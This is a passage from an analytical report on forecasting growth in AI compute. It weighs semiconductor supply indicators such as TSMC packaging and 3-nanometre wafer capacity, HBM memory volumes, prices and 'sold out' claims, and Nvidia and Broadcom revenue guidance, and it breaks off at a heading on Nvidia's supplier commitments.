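Reported plans for packaging extend much further ahead, and they have changed quickly. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that TSMC would expand CoWoS capacity by over 60% by 2027, and that the shortage would begin to ease slightly by then. In July, Chen (2026) cited market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. By October, industry estimates were over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The baselines may differ slightly, but the planned expansion seems to have nearly doubled in six months, from over 60% to 114%.

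TSMC's estimate of its equipment needs rose by a similar amount. Cliff Hou, one of its senior operations executives, said that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated.

If the October figures are year-end levels, average packaging capacity will grow about 1.6-fold in 2026 and 1.9-fold in 2027. If compute per wafer also keeps rising 1.5-fold a year, compute could grow about 2.5-fold in 2026, matching the recent trend, and 2.8-fold in 2027. This is a rough upper limit. The 1.5-fold figure comes from a single year in which Blackwell replaced an older generation, and the calculation assumes nothing else is scarce.

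Packaging plans depend on tool deliveries. Chen reported that tool makers needed at least seven to nine months to deliver and were still waiting in July for TSMC to divide up its orders. Tools ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027, and the chips they package would go on sale about two months later. Tool orders therefore lead chip sales by at least nine months, compared with eight weeks for packaging.

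Testing could hold output below the packaging limit. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. A forecaster who counted only packaging wafers would miss this. GlobalFoundries will add supply by making interposers (the silicon base that connects the chips in a package) for TSMC in the US, but production won't ramp up until the first half of 2028.

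### Why full wafer lines said little about AI in 2025

The four designers' accelerators used about 10% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, up from about 7% in 2024. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably bought more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

Another Epoch AI estimate puts the 2025 share at 12%, mainly because it counts wafers from an earlier period. The 10% figure uses all the wafers made in calendar 2025, about 3.8 million. For the 12% figure, Epoch AI assumes that factories make dies 16 weeks before chips ship, so it compares 2025's chips with the wafers made from September 2024 to August 2025, about 3.4 million. Using the smaller total raises the 10% figure to about 11.3%.

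Different assumptions about unfinished chips could explain the rest. The 12% estimate assumes that half of Nvidia's and AMD's unfinished chips consisted only of a processor die, while the later estimate assumes 30% for Nvidia. A bare die costs much less than a die with memory attached, so the same dollar value of inventory represents more dies if more of them are bare.

AI accounts for only 10% or 12% of TSMC's advanced-node work, so total utilisation hardly depends on it. If the four designers had halved their wafer orders in 2025, TSMC would have lost about 5% of that work and the supply of new accelerators would have halved. Utilisation might not have changed, because makers of phone and laptop chips were waiting for capacity and could have taken much of what was freed. In fact, the designers' wafer use roughly doubled that year, from about 180,000 to 380,000, on lines that were heavily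 used throughout.

### The 3-nanometre shortage of 2026

AI chips used much more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2026, because most new accelerators moved to it at once. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's newer TPUs all use the 3-nanometre family. TrendForce explains that phone and PC chips had not yet moved to 2 nanometres in large numbers, so they competed with AI chips for the same wafers. Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at 3 nanometres, and switching suppliers was slow because designers settle most chip designs one to three years in advance.

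In the SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They count the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI systems as well as accelerators, so their share is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, but the rise is still large. TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). At that rate, 60% of a year's output would be about 1.2 million wafers, three times what the four designers used across the 3- and 5-nanometre families in 2025.

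With a share this high, AI companies have much less room to grow by outbidding other customers. Taking every remaining 3-nanometre wafer would raise their supply by about two-thirds in 2026 but by only 16% in 2027. If Chiam and colleagues are right, growth in AI's share multiplies AI's wafer supply by about 1.4 in 2027 and by at most 1.16 after that. AI's share of a node could therefore be used to forecast a slowdown a year or more ahead, because growth from taking over other customers' wafers has to end. The forecast is less reliable if accelerators move to 2 nanometres, where AI's share would start lower.

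Phones are the main source of extra wafers until then. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving 25% of the year's 437,000 smartphone wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. At roughly 8.8 H100-equivalents per Rubin, a rule-of-thumb figure, the extra Rubins would provide about 6 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 3.9 million the whole industry sold in the third quarter of 2025. The extra chips would also need memory and packaging, which may not be available.

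This could happen without any change in the figures most people watch. Phone makers had planned for slight growth in 2026, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs that rising memory prices would turn it into a fall of more than 10%. If AI companies took over the wafers that phone makers cancelled, TSMC's lines would stay full and its total output would be about the same, but the supply of accelerators would rise sharply.

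Reports of which customers get the wafers can therefore add information that totals don't include. In September Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip division was getting more 3-nanometre wafers after sending more AI chip designs to production. Amazon publishes no regular shipment figures, so this increase may be one of the earlier signs of growth in Trainium.

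Forecasts of which production line would be tightest have quickly become outdated. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that packaging constraints were easing and that TSMC was sizing its packaging lines to match the wafers available. Four months later, Wei described packaging as a limit on customers' growth.

### TSMC's revenue by node

TSMC's split of wafer revenue by node is the most reliable public data on these lines, and it comes out about two weeks after each quarter ends. The shares below come from TSMC (2025), TSMC's July 2026 results call and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Total revenue rose 41%, and the growth column assumes that wafers' share of it stayed constant.

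| Node | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Revenue growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | none | 3% | 8% | new |
| 3 nm | 23% | 30% | 33% | about 100% |
| 5 nm | 37% | 33% | 28% | about 7% |
| 7 nm | 14% | 11% | 10% | about 1% |

TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre wafers roughly doubled in a year and passed its 5-nanometre revenue. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) had reported a forecast of this change in September and linked it particularly to Rubin. Accelerators go on sale about ten weeks after TSMC finishes their wafers, so the rise of about 28% in 3-nanometre revenue between the second and third quarters is consistent with an increase in Rubin sales late in 2026.

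But higher prices could account for much of that jump. TechNode reported that TSMC planned to raise its 3-nanometre prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. If every customer paid the full increase, wafer volume rose only about 11%. Revenue from smartphone chips also rose 10% in the quarter, so some of the extra wafers probably went into phones. A forecaster can't tell from the node split alone how much of the growth came from AI.

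Slow growth in the 5-nanometre row isn't clear evidence of weak demand for Blackwell either, because TSMC's tool conversions can also slow it. High-performance computing supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that category includes more than AI, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes.

### Published utilisation rates

TSMC doesn't publish utilisation by node. The closest official evidence is its explanation of changes in its profit margin. On its July call, TSMC attributed part of a 1.5-point rise in gross margin to slightly higher overall utilisation, which includes factories making older chips for cars and household devices. The margin then fell in the third quarter because new 2-nanometre lines were expensive to start up, so margin is also an imperfect proxy for utilisation.

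The figures by node that do circulate are mostly forecasts:

- TweakTown's *TSMC's entire 3nm and 5nm production expected to be '100% booked'* passes on a projection of 100% for both nodes in the first half of 2026, from unnamed industry sources in a Taiwanese newspaper.
- Chiam and colleagues expected effective 3-nanometre utilisation above 100% in the second half of 2026.
- KGI Securities, a brokerage, expects more than 120% in 2027, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported.

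A line's utilization can exceed 100% because it is measured against official capacity. TSMC gets extra wafers by running its lines harder and moving some production steps to other factories. A figure of 120% for 3 nanometres may therefore partly reflect the use of another node's tools.

A forecaster can try to estimate utilisation from public data. The second-quarter node split implies about $10.5 billion of 3-nanometre revenue. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 175,000 wafers a month, which would equal or slightly exceed TechNode's estimate of capacity. But Epoch AI considers prices from $17,000 to $22,000 plausible. Together with the range for capacity, that puts utilisation between about 90% and 130%, which is too wide to distinguish a line with spare capacity from one with a long queue.

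Utilisation also stops tracking demand when lines are full, because the rate is the same whether demand is slightly or vastly above supply. By February, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were already booked through the end of 2027, according to TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026). The rate has become more sensitive to a fall in AI demand, since the lines would lose about 30% of their work if AI buyers halved their orders for 3-nanometre wafers. But those bookings, and phone makers taking up the freed capacity, could hide the drop for more than a year.

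### Capital spending and new factories

TSMC's capital spending is the earliest signal of future wafer supply. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors in July that higher spending always goes with better growth opportunities in later years. After this year's $60–64 billion, analysts expect an average of about $75 billion for 2027, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张. JPMorgan forecasts $90 billion for 2027 and $109 billion for 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*.

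Huang's rule failed its most important test, because a forecaster relying on it would have missed the sixfold growth in AI compute in 2023. Demand for AI chips began to surge in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, as Chiam and colleagues point out. In 2023, accelerators were a small part of advanced-node output, so their production could grow quickly without new factories. The slow spending of 2023 and 2024 was a better guide to the 3-nanometre shortage in 2026. By then TSMC had run out of finished cleanrooms (the dust-free halls that hold its tools), and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for the next two years.

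TSMC's total budget is a weak indicator for accelerators because 70–80% of it, or $42–51 billion, is going into advanced nodes that also serve phones and ordinary processors. Another 10–20%, or $6–13 billion, covers packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Packaging spending could double within that range without TSMC changing its published split.

Quarterly spending is also uneven. TSMC spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $13.8 billion in the third, bringing its nine-month total to $40.6 billion. To meet its budget, it would have to spend $19–23 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40% more than in the third. A shortfall could simply mean that tools arrived late. Higher spending forecasts don't necessarily mean more wafers either, because analysts raised theirs partly to account for more expensive equipment.

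New factories are a more concrete signal. TSMC has nearly 20 wafer and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). They include the four 3-nanometre factories due to start production in 2027 and 2028. TSMC also expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. Wei said in October that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. TSMC's decision to build more 3-nanometre factories, and then to add one to the plan, is therefore unusually strong evidence that it expects the demand to last.

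JPMorgan expects TSMC to add 117,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual pace. TSMC made about 325,000 advanced-node wafers a month at the end of 2025. Allowing for what it added in 2026, the new capacity would raise supply by roughly 30% a year. Compute has been growing about 150% a year, so most of that growth would have to come from taking more wafers from phones or getting more compute from each wafer. If AI's share of 3-nanometre output does reach 86% in 2027, there will be few wafers left to take on those lines. Compute could then stay on trend in 2028 only if compute per wafer almost doubled in a year or AI companies took a growing share of 2-nanometre wafers. A slowdown in 2028 is therefore plausible, although this depends on two forecasts that analysts could easily revise.

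### The three measures on the five tests

| Test | Utilisation | AI's share of a node or of packaging | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | About 8 to 10 weeks at best, and late when there is a queue | About one quarter for past data, and a year or more for forecasts | At least 9 months for packaging tools and 3 to 5 years for factories |
| Coverage | All customers, including phone makers | Mostly four designers, and TSMC's lines only for packaging | TSMC, but not rival packaging firms |
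| Directness | Poor, because it needs AI's share as well | Needs total output and compute per wafer | An upper limit on output, before allowing for other customers |
| Publication delay | No official figures by node | More than four months for Epoch AI's series | About two weeks after each quarter |
| Revision | Hard to check against anything | 10% to 12% for the same year | Very large for packaging plans |

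Utilisation is the weakest of the three. It would be most useful when lines have spare capacity, and TSMC's advanced lines have little.

AI's share is the best indicator of what kind of growth is happening, but the published data cover a short period and are updated slowly. Epoch AI's figures stop at the end of 2025, and in June 2026 it still listed only the first release of the dataset. The SemiAnalysis forecasts are more current, but they come from a model whose details only subscribers can see. A forecaster using either source would be relying on someone else's chip counts.

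Planned packaging capacity is probably the best of these measures for forecasting growth a year ahead, because most high-end accelerators need CoWoS, few other products do, and the tools take less than a year to arrive. The estimates change too much to give an exact number, but the direction of the revisions may be useful. The estimates for 2027 rose between April and October 2026 as TSMC's customers asked for more, months before the new tools could produce anything. However, customers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they need, and TSMC would then cut its plans just as quickly.

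## Memory supply and demand: high-bandwidth memory

AI companies buy nearly all HBM, so its supply should track accelerator output closely. Epoch AI estimates that the four main US designers used $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025, about 60% of their $52.1 billion in chip component costs. But HBM has no public spot price. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell it under private contracts and don't consistently report their HBM sales, so analysts have to estimate the market from partial information in the suppliers' accounts.

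### Estimating the market from one supplier

Epoch AI divides a supplier's revenue by its share of the market:

$$\text{HBM market} = \frac{\text{one supplier's HBM revenue}}{\text{that supplier's share of HBM sales}}$$

The shares come from Counterpoint Research. Micron's HBM revenue is the easiest to find because the company announced sales of over $1 billion for its quarter to February 2025, nearly 50% more for the next quarter, and nearly $2 billion for the quarter to August. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. SK Hynix disclosed that HBM made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth, and Epoch AI multiplies the company's DRAM revenue by those percentages to estimate its HBM revenue.

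Epoch AI then checks its quarterly estimates against annual totals. Micron put the whole high-bandwidth memory market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to $18.4 billion and $35.1 billion, but it chose them with those totals in mind, so the match is not independent confirmation.

| Quarter | HBM market | Four designers' share | Four designers' use |
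|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.5 billion | 64–68% | about $1.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $3.5 billion | 64–68% | about $2.3 billion |
| Q3 2024 | $4.9 billion | 64–68% | about $3.2 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $7.5 billion | about 64% | about $4.9 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $6.5 billion | about 85% | about $5.6 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $7.9 billion | about 80% | about $6.3 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $9.5 billion | 92% | about $8.7 billion |
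| Q4 2025 | $11.2 billion | 97% | about $10.9 billion |

(The share for the second quarter of 2025 is the one that makes the four quarters match Epoch AI's annual figure.)

When the HBM market is estimated by dividing a supplier's revenue by its market share, most of the error comes from the share. Micron's revenue of nearly $2 billion implies a market of $9.5 billion if Micron had about 21% of sales, but $10.5 billion if it had 19%. Analysts' share estimates for 2026 differ by much more than that. Nomura's data give SK Hynix almost half the market, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan* (2026). But 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that Bernstein estimates Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. With Micron also in the market, both can't be true of the same quarter. Dividing SK Hynix's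 revenue by 38% instead of 48% would raise the market estimate by 26%, which is more than the market grew in any quarter of 2025.

A single supplier's growth is not a reliable measure of growth in the whole HBM market. Micron's HBM revenue roughly doubled between early 2025 and that summer, while Epoch AI's estimate of the total market rose 46%.

### How much goes into AI chips

The figures for the designers' HBM use come from the same chip counts as Epoch AI's packaging estimates, so they are circular in the same way. Use grew about 2.6-fold in 2025, close to the 2.7-fold growth in compute sold, while the HBM market only about doubled. Use outgrew the market because the designers' share of the year's supply rose from about 66% to 90%, with Nvidia's share alone rising from 46% to 69%. A forecaster who knew the exact size of the 2025 market in advance but assumed a constant share would still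 have forecast too little compute. The designers' share now has little room left to rise, so later growth has to come from more HBM production or from chips that need less of it.

TrendForce's figures for 2025, as cited by Epoch AI, broadly agree. They put Nvidia's share of HBM by value at 68%, AMD's at 10%, Google's at 9% and Amazon's at 8%, for a total of 95%.

The rise from 92% to 97% at the end of 2025 depends heavily on how Epoch AI dates Nvidia's inventory. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI treats about $1.4 billion of that as unused HBM. It assigns 30% of this stock to the third quarter and 70% to the fourth. An even split would put the share at about 95% in both quarters. Epoch AI warns that its figure for the last quarter is sensitive to this choice. It's safe to conclude that HBM was very scarce in the second half of 2025, but not that it was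 getting scarcer.

### The stockpile of late 2024

US controls on HBM exports to China took effect at the end of December 2024, and Chinese companies bought as much as they could beforehand. The HBM market grew 53% that quarter. About $2.65 billion of the quarter's $7.5 billion in HBM went to users outside the four designers, roughly $1 billion more than in the quarter before. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million HBM stacks to China in December alone. Epoch AI values them at $1.3–1.7 billion, assuming 16 gigabytes a stack and $12 to $15 a gigabyte.

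The four designers used about 15% more HBM than before in the first quarter of 2025, even though the HBM market shrank by 13%. Sales to untracked users fell by about $1.7 billion, more than the $1.0 billion drop in the whole market, so the decline was easy to misread as the end of the boom. DRAM revenue also fell 5.5% that quarter, according to TrendForce figures reported in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

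Compute sold grew only 12% in the quarter after the dip, but growth soon recovered. The lull after Blackwell's launch is a better explanation for the slow quarter, though a forecaster who took the dip as a warning might have felt vindicated.

The stockpile eventually became AI compute. Huawei's 910B uses four stacks, so 7 million stacks are enough for 1.75 million chips, while SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's entire 2025 output at about 805,000. Memory bought in one month therefore probably took a year or more to reach finished accelerators, instead of the usual eight weeks. This delay can't be seen in total HBM sales, only in the split by user, which Epoch AI did not publish until 2026.

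### Two kinds of memory from the same wafers

The three suppliers make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same limited pool of wafers, so making more of one leaves less capacity for the other. Sean (2026) reports in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* that HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM to take nearly 30% of the three companies' DRAM wafers in 2027, up from 23% in 2026, according to ITHome's *NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026).

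Those figures allow a rough forecast of HBM volume. If HBM needs 3.5 times as many wafers per gigabyte as other DRAM, 23% of wafers yields about 8% of DRAM output in gigabytes, and 30% yields about 11%. *Samsung's Memory Chip Production Capacity Is Reportedly Booked Until 2029* (Krishna) puts growth in total DRAM output at around 20–25% in 2027. HBM output would then grow about 1.7-fold. This is probably a little high, because newer generations of HBM are harder to make and take more resources per gigabyte.

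Compute could still grow faster than 1.7-fold, because a switch from the B300 to Rubin would stretch the available HBM much further.

TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte. With volume up 1.7-fold, the market would grow about 3.8-fold in dollars. Epoch AI's dollar-based method would therefore need new price assumptions. If actual prices were 10% higher than assumed, the method would put the four designers' share at 88% when it was really 97%, and memory would seem to have become easier to get.

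Memory prices this high also distort capital spending as an indicator of compute growth. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put memory of all kinds at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending up 50% in 2027. On those numbers, non-memory spending would fall about 9% that year.

Some of the rise in HBM prices has little to do with accelerators. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* predicted that DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, would become more profitable during 2026 than HBM3e, the type of HBM in Blackwell chips. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* relays TrendForce's later finding that this had happened for server memory, and its explanation that if a buyer refuses the HBM price, the supplier can use the wafers for ordinary DRAM instead. A shortage of server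 memory can therefore raise HBM prices even without more demand for accelerators. Suppliers don't seem to have moved many wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM, since HBM's share of their wafers is still rising.

Chip designers have responded by planning to put less memory on each chip. TrendForce reported in September 2026 that several were considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望* (2026). The same number of dies would then make 50% more stacks, but each gigabyte would cost 10–20% more because every stack needs its own base die regardless of height. Anyone following memory per chip could mistake this for weaker demand. SK Hynix said on its October results call that it showed the opposite, because customers were trying to build more accelerators from a fixed supply. SK Hynix has reason to prefer that explanation, but TrendForce,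 which doesn't sell memory, gives much the same one.

### What "sold out" covers

In October 2025, SK Hynix said that its HBM had been sold out since 2023 and that its memory chips of every type were virtually sold out through 2026 (The Asia Business Daily, *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027*, 2025). A year later, it said that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 and that the shortage would probably last through 2030.

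SK Hynix's booking horizon went from one year to three, but the 2026 claim includes more than signed orders. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), it combines long-term contracts with demand that SK Hynix was still discussing with customers. The contracts cover more than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix considers the rest highly likely to become orders because it reflects customers' purchasing plans. That may be true today, but customers would change those plans if growth slowed.

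Reports about 2027 have the same problem. In August, *存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄* (鲍, 2026) relayed a DigiTimes story that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had allocated all their 2027 DRAM and HBM. The summary of the original story, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026), says only that suppliers had completed much of their negotiations. In November, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company had sold 75% of its 2027 supply (Thomas, *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028*). Micron presumably had customers in mind for the other 25% but no firm orders.

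The allocation rate, the fraction of their requests that buyers receive, looks more informative because it is a number. 鲍 puts it at 60–70% of buyers' original targets for 2027. SK Hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply, which implies a rate below 50%. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, reports a forecast that supply will meet about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. The article also says that suppliers need to raise output by 12% a year to close the gap and will manage about 7.5%. After two years, output at the faster rate would be only 8.5% higher than at the slower one, far too little to close a 40% gap, so the figures can't all describe the same market.

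Rationing also inflates requests. Suppose real demand is 30% above supply and buyers expect to receive 65% of what they request. A buyer who needs 100 units then requests 154. Total requests come to twice the supply, the ratio SK Hynix reports, but the real shortfall is less than a quarter of what buyers need. Customers may also place the same request with all three suppliers. If buyers came to expect supply to improve, they would cut their requests sharply without using any less memory.

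Prepaid contracts are better evidence of demand than requests because deposits make it expensive for customers to inflate their orders. SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers by October, up from 10 a quarter earlier. These agreements typically last five years and include deposits and an agreed price range. Micron has 26 multiyear agreements backed by $32 billion of customer commitments, mostly cash, and many set a minimum price. According to Krishna, Samsung has signed 10 customers, is negotiating with 10 more, and wants contracts to cover 60–70% of its memory capacity by 2030.

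Outsiders can't easily judge how firm these agreements are. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* found that neither company's quarterly report discloses the terms, and that both allow volumes and delivery dates to change with customer demand. A customer that backs out might lose its deposit and its place in the queue. That gives customers a strong reason to keep buying during a shortage, but a weaker one during a glut, when a place in the queue has no value.

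### Warnings of a glut

Memory suppliers have a long history of building too much. Veteran memory analyst Jim Handy explains in The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026) that this happens because today's output reflects demand forecasts from two years ago. Demand has beaten those forecasts, so there is a shortage. If demand in 2028 falls short of what suppliers expect now, there will be a surplus. Handy thinks gross margins could then drop from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters.

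Two well-known warnings about HBM have already failed. One came from Morgan Stanley, which warned in September 2024 that the market could be oversupplied in 2025. SK Hynix reported a record quarterly profit of 7 trillion won the next month, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*, but that quarter was almost over when the warning came out, so the profit is weak evidence against it. The stronger evidence is that the HBM market roughly doubled in 2025, and by the second half the four designers were using over 90% of it. Morgan Stanley's view would have looked right for a few months in early 2025, when the market dipped after the Chinese stockpiling.

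Goldman Sachs warned in July 2025 that HBM prices could fall in 2026. By late 2025, TrendForce reported stronger HBM3e prices for 2026 because DDR5 had become profitable enough to compete for the same capacity. Epoch AI found that HBM prices spiked in early 2026. Without a public price series, it's hard to say how far the 2026 average rose above 2025's, but a glut clearly didn't happen. The warning was wrong partly because of the market for ordinary memory, so it is weak evidence that HBM forecasts based on accelerator demand are always too pessimistic.

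On 27 November 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028, according to UDN's *兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. In its pessimistic case, they would fall from the end of 2027. Its reasons include new factories, limits on electricity for data centres, and Chinese cloud companies' cuts to their server memory orders, which North American companies have mostly absorbed so far. Earlier in 2026, Jason Chen, the head of the computer maker Acer, accused memory companies of hyping the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026). Acer buys memory, so it has an interest in lower prices.

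SemiAnalysis's revision matters more for AI compute because it concerns HBM directly. The firm cut its forecast of 2028 HBM demand, measured in bits, by about 30%, and its forecast of 2028 accelerator spending from $1.054 trillion to $758 billion. Spending would still rise 21% from the $627 billion it expects in 2027, compared with 68% under the old 2028 forecast. If supply would otherwise have met 65% of HBM demand in 2028, a 30% cut in demand would raise that share to about 93%, removing most of the shortage without creating a glut.

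SK Hynix says it is guarding against a surplus. It will build the shells of its new factories early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install tools as demand requires, according to 권 and 박. That should shorten the two-year lag that Handy describes. It would also make factory construction a weaker signal of future memory supply, because a finished building might stay empty.

A fall in memory prices could accompany either faster or slower growth in compute. If prices fell because new factories had opened, accelerators would get cheaper and compute might grow faster. If they fell because cloud companies had cancelled orders, compute growth would slow. Shipments of high-bandwidth memory can be used to distinguish the two cases, since they would keep rising quickly only in the first.

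### Volume, price and "sold out" claims as signals

Volume is the most useful of the three, and annual contracts make it a leading indicator. SK Hynix had finished negotiating its HBM volumes and prices for 2027 by late October 2026, between two and fourteen months before it will deliver the memory. It doesn't publish the amounts, so forecasters have to rely on estimates such as TrendForce's wafer shares. Coverage is excellent, because the total includes HBM for chips that Epoch AI's sales series leaves out, such as those of Microsoft and Meta. The main weakness is that volume measures compute only indirectly, since memory per H100-equivalent differs about 3.5-fold between the B300 and Rubin. Suppliers publish their accounts within about a month of the end of each quarter, but the market shares needed to turn them into a total can be revised substantially.

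Epoch AI also tracks memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory. The combined bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million terabytes per second and is growing 4.1-fold a year. This measure doesn't depend on prices and is a good guide to capacity for running models. It gives no advance signal of compute growth, though, because it counts chips that have already shipped.

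HBM prices are a poor predictor of compute because they respond to the market for ordinary memory as well as to AI demand. TrendForce also revises its price forecasts quickly. In October 2025, before negotiations had finished, it raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. Long contracts may make prices less informative, because a price that can move only within an agreed range will react late to a fall in demand. HBM prices are most useful for correcting other indicators, since a forecaster needs them to work out how much of a rise in capital spending or suppliers' revenue comes from extra hardware rather than higher prices.

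Suppliers' claims that HBM is "sold out" extend furthest ahead, up to three years, but are the least useful indicator. HBM was sold out in 2023, when compute sales grew sixfold, and was still sold out after growth had dropped to about 2.5-fold a year, so the claims did not indicate the one clear slowdown on record. If a supplier stopped making the claim, that would be strong evidence of weaker demand, but it would probably come late, because customers would have cut their requests first. The share of capacity under prepaid contract might be an earlier sign. SK Hynix intends to hold that share at around half, so a fall well below half would mean that customers were no longer willing to pay in advance.

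## Order books: supplier guidance and purchase commitments

The multiyear contracts that memory suppliers have signed also appear in their customers' accounts as purchase commitments. Nvidia reports its total commitments every quarter, along with its inventories of parts and finished chips. Nvidia and Broadcom also publish guidance, a revenue forecast for the quarter ahead, and both now describe demand one or two years out. All these figures come from companies that want to impress investors but can also see their own orders, which outside analysts can't.

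### Quarterly guidance and results

Nvidia and Broadcom issue guidance about three to six weeks into the quarter it covers. The table compares the midpoint of that guidance with actual revenue, in billions of dollars. The figures are total revenue for Nvidia and AI chip revenue for Broadcom.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia guidance | Nvidia result | Gap | Broadcom guidance | Broadcom result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
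| April/May 2025 | 43.0 | 44.1 | +2% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0% |
| July/August 2025 | 45.0 | 46.7 | +4% | 5.1 | 5.2 | +2% |
| October/November 2025 | 54.0 | 57.0 | +6% | 6.2 | 6.5 | +5% |
| January/February 2026 | 65.0 | 68.1 | +5% | 8.2 | 8.4 | +2% |

Nvidia's results averaged 4% above its guidance midpoints and Broadcom's 2%, and neither company missed. Nvidia's gap later widened to 7% in the quarter to October 2026, when its midpoint was $108.0 billion and its revenue was $115.8 billion, according to *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), a German market report. Shipments of older Hopper GPUs to China supplied $2.4 billion of that. Analysts had expected $109.0 billion, so they had barely allowed for Nvidia's habit of guiding low.

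A forecaster can correct for a steady bias in guidance, but guidance also has to rise and fall with growth, as it did in 2025. In May, Nvidia's guidance implied growth of 2% for the coming quarter, and growth in compute sold fell from 43% to 12% over roughly the same months. In August, the guidance implied 16%, and compute growth recovered to 28%. This is only one episode, though, and the May figure was low partly because export controls had just stopped sales of the H20.

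The latest guidance points to another slow quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, up 12% from the quarter before, but the January quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. At the same weekly rate, 13 weeks would bring in about $121 billion, a rise of 4%. Revenue usually exceeds guidance by 4% to 7%, which would raise that growth to 9% to 12%, compared with 18% to 22% in each of the previous five quarters. Part of the slowdown comes from China, where the guidance assumes no data-centre compute sales.

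Compute growth may slow less than revenue growth. Nvidia's Rubin generation brought in nearly $20 billion in the October quarter, its first. If Rubin's 8-bit rating is about 3.5 times the B300's, as the rule of thumb suggests, a dollar spent on Rubin buys more compute than a dollar spent on the B300 unless Rubin's price is at least 3.5 times as high.

Guidance can also give an early estimate of shipments. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion in the quarter to early November 2026, up 30% from $16.7 billion. If TPUs' price and share of that revenue stay the same, TPU shipments would rise from about 800,000 to just over a million. This method fails when the product mix changes, as it did in the quarter to August. The mix is changing again because Broadcom is now shipping the TPU 8i to Google in high volume and adding chips for Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom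 reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

### Nvidia's commitments to suppliers

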